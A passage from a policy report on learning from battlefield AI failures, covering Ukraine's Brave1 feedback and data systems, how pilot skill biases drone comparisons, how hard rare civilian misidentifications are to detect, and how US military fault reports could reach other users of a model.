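Ukraine has a much faster feedback loop between soldiers and manufacturers. Brave1, a government-backed defense technology organization, runs a platform where frontline troops order equipment and submit feedback from their own phones. More than 1,500 military units can buy through the system, and orders reach the front in an average of seven days or less, according to Columbia SIPA (2026). Battlefield data also automatically generate purchasing decisions. A company whose drones stop working under new Russian jamming can therefore lose orders quickly, which gives it a strong reason to fix them.

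The United States could not copy this system directly, because its classification practices do not allow such open use of personal phones. Ukraine accepts some risk of exposing information in exchange for speed. That choice makes more sense for a country fighting for survival than for one preparing for a possible war. The US military could still move more of its routine fault reports onto less restricted networks.

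Ukraine also supplies combat data for training AI. In January 2026 it opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for training and testing models, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies now use it, especially for countering attack drones such as the Shahed. In March, Ukraine opened a portal that gives allied governments and defense companies access to more than two million hours of drone footage. It adds over five terabytes a day, according to DW.

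Developers who train AI on Ukraine's war data send their code to a secure platform, which runs it on the data. They "cannot copy or extract the data itself," a Ukrainian defense official said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. The US military could use the same arrangement to let companies learn from field errors without giving them the footage. It would still need to check that a trained model did not reveal sensitive details of its training data.

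Combat feedback is good for finding problems that soldiers notice right away, such as lost connections, short battery life and missed vehicles. It also reflects the real jamming and improvised tactics that a test range might omit. But it doesn't separate the product's quality from its users' skill. Ukrainian experts cited by LSE IDEAS (2026) attributed 80% of an uncrewed mission's success to the pilot. That figure is a judgment, but even a smaller effect could distort comparisons between products.

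Suppose expert pilots hit their targets on 60% of missions and beginners on 20%, whichever of two drones they fly. If experts fly 75% of the first drone's missions and 25% of the second's, the first will have a 50% hit rate and the second 30%, although the drones are equally good. An automatic purchasing system might then reward the first drone's maker for the skill of the pilots. Comparing hit rates among pilots of similar experience would help, as would having the same pilots fly both drones.

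Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a model mistakes civilians for soldiers in one strike out of 1,000, a unit that carries out 300 strikes has about a 74% chance of never encountering the error. If investigators recognize only one in ten of these mistakes, it would take about 30,000 strikes to have a 95% chance of recording one. By then the model would probably have made about 30.

A successful hit can also hide a wrong identification. The video may show a drone hitting its target, and the soldier may sincerely report a success, even if the person was a civilian. If an annotator then labels that person as a soldier, the next model will learn the mistake as a correct example. Combat data therefore need independent checks from sources such as ground investigations, local witnesses and medical records, especially for strikes on people. Investigators should also examine a random sample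 of apparently successful strikes, because investigations that start only after a complaint will miss victims whose families cannot complain.

### How reports of failures reach other buyers

Militaries report different kinds of failure through different systems. Safety investigators examine crashes, cyber specialists handle intrusions, program offices collect equipment faults, and commands assess reports of civilian deaths. An AI error can fall under all of these systems or none. If an officer notices that a decision aid has mistaken a clinic for a command post and rejects the target, nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The officer may see no reason to file a report, even though the next officer could miss the same mistake.

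Civilian reporting of AI incidents has similar gaps. Rao and colleagues describe uncertainty about where to report bad model behavior that is not a security flaw. Public databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. This reliance on news makes them especially poor at counting military incidents, which often become public only through leaks, as the Navy's drone-boat failures did. A rise in entries could mean that systems have become worse, that more people are using them, or that journalists have found better sources.

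Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires the CDAO to monitor AI in autonomous weapons and advise the Secretary of Defense. The independent test office sets standards for how programs collect data after fielding. These duties give central officials a reason to look across programs, but the Responsible AI Division, whose job includes monitoring, is badly short of staff, according to Oliverio. GAO reports that another branch of the CDAO's office plans to gather and share lessons from the department's responsible AI tools and practices. This would be useful, but a unit with a dangerous model needs a warning about the specific version it is using.

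Officials need to know who uses each version of a model so that warnings reach the right people. The September 2026 software instruction requires teams to record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software. Extending this requirement to models inside weapons and decision aids would let officials who find a fault in one program's model identify other programs that bought it. Contracts could also require a company to tell all its government customers when any of them finds a serious fault.

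Secrecy and commercial interests would still limit what such a warning could contain. A notice that a model fails under a certain kind of camouflage would help an enemy, and a company might argue that the details were trade secrets. The department could immediately tell every user to stop using the affected version for a particular task, then send the technical details to cleared testers. Those testers would need the authority and money to check whether their own system had the same fault. Without that authority and money, a warning may change little, just as the military's knowledge of the Patriot's identification problems did not lead to a robust fix before the 2003 war.
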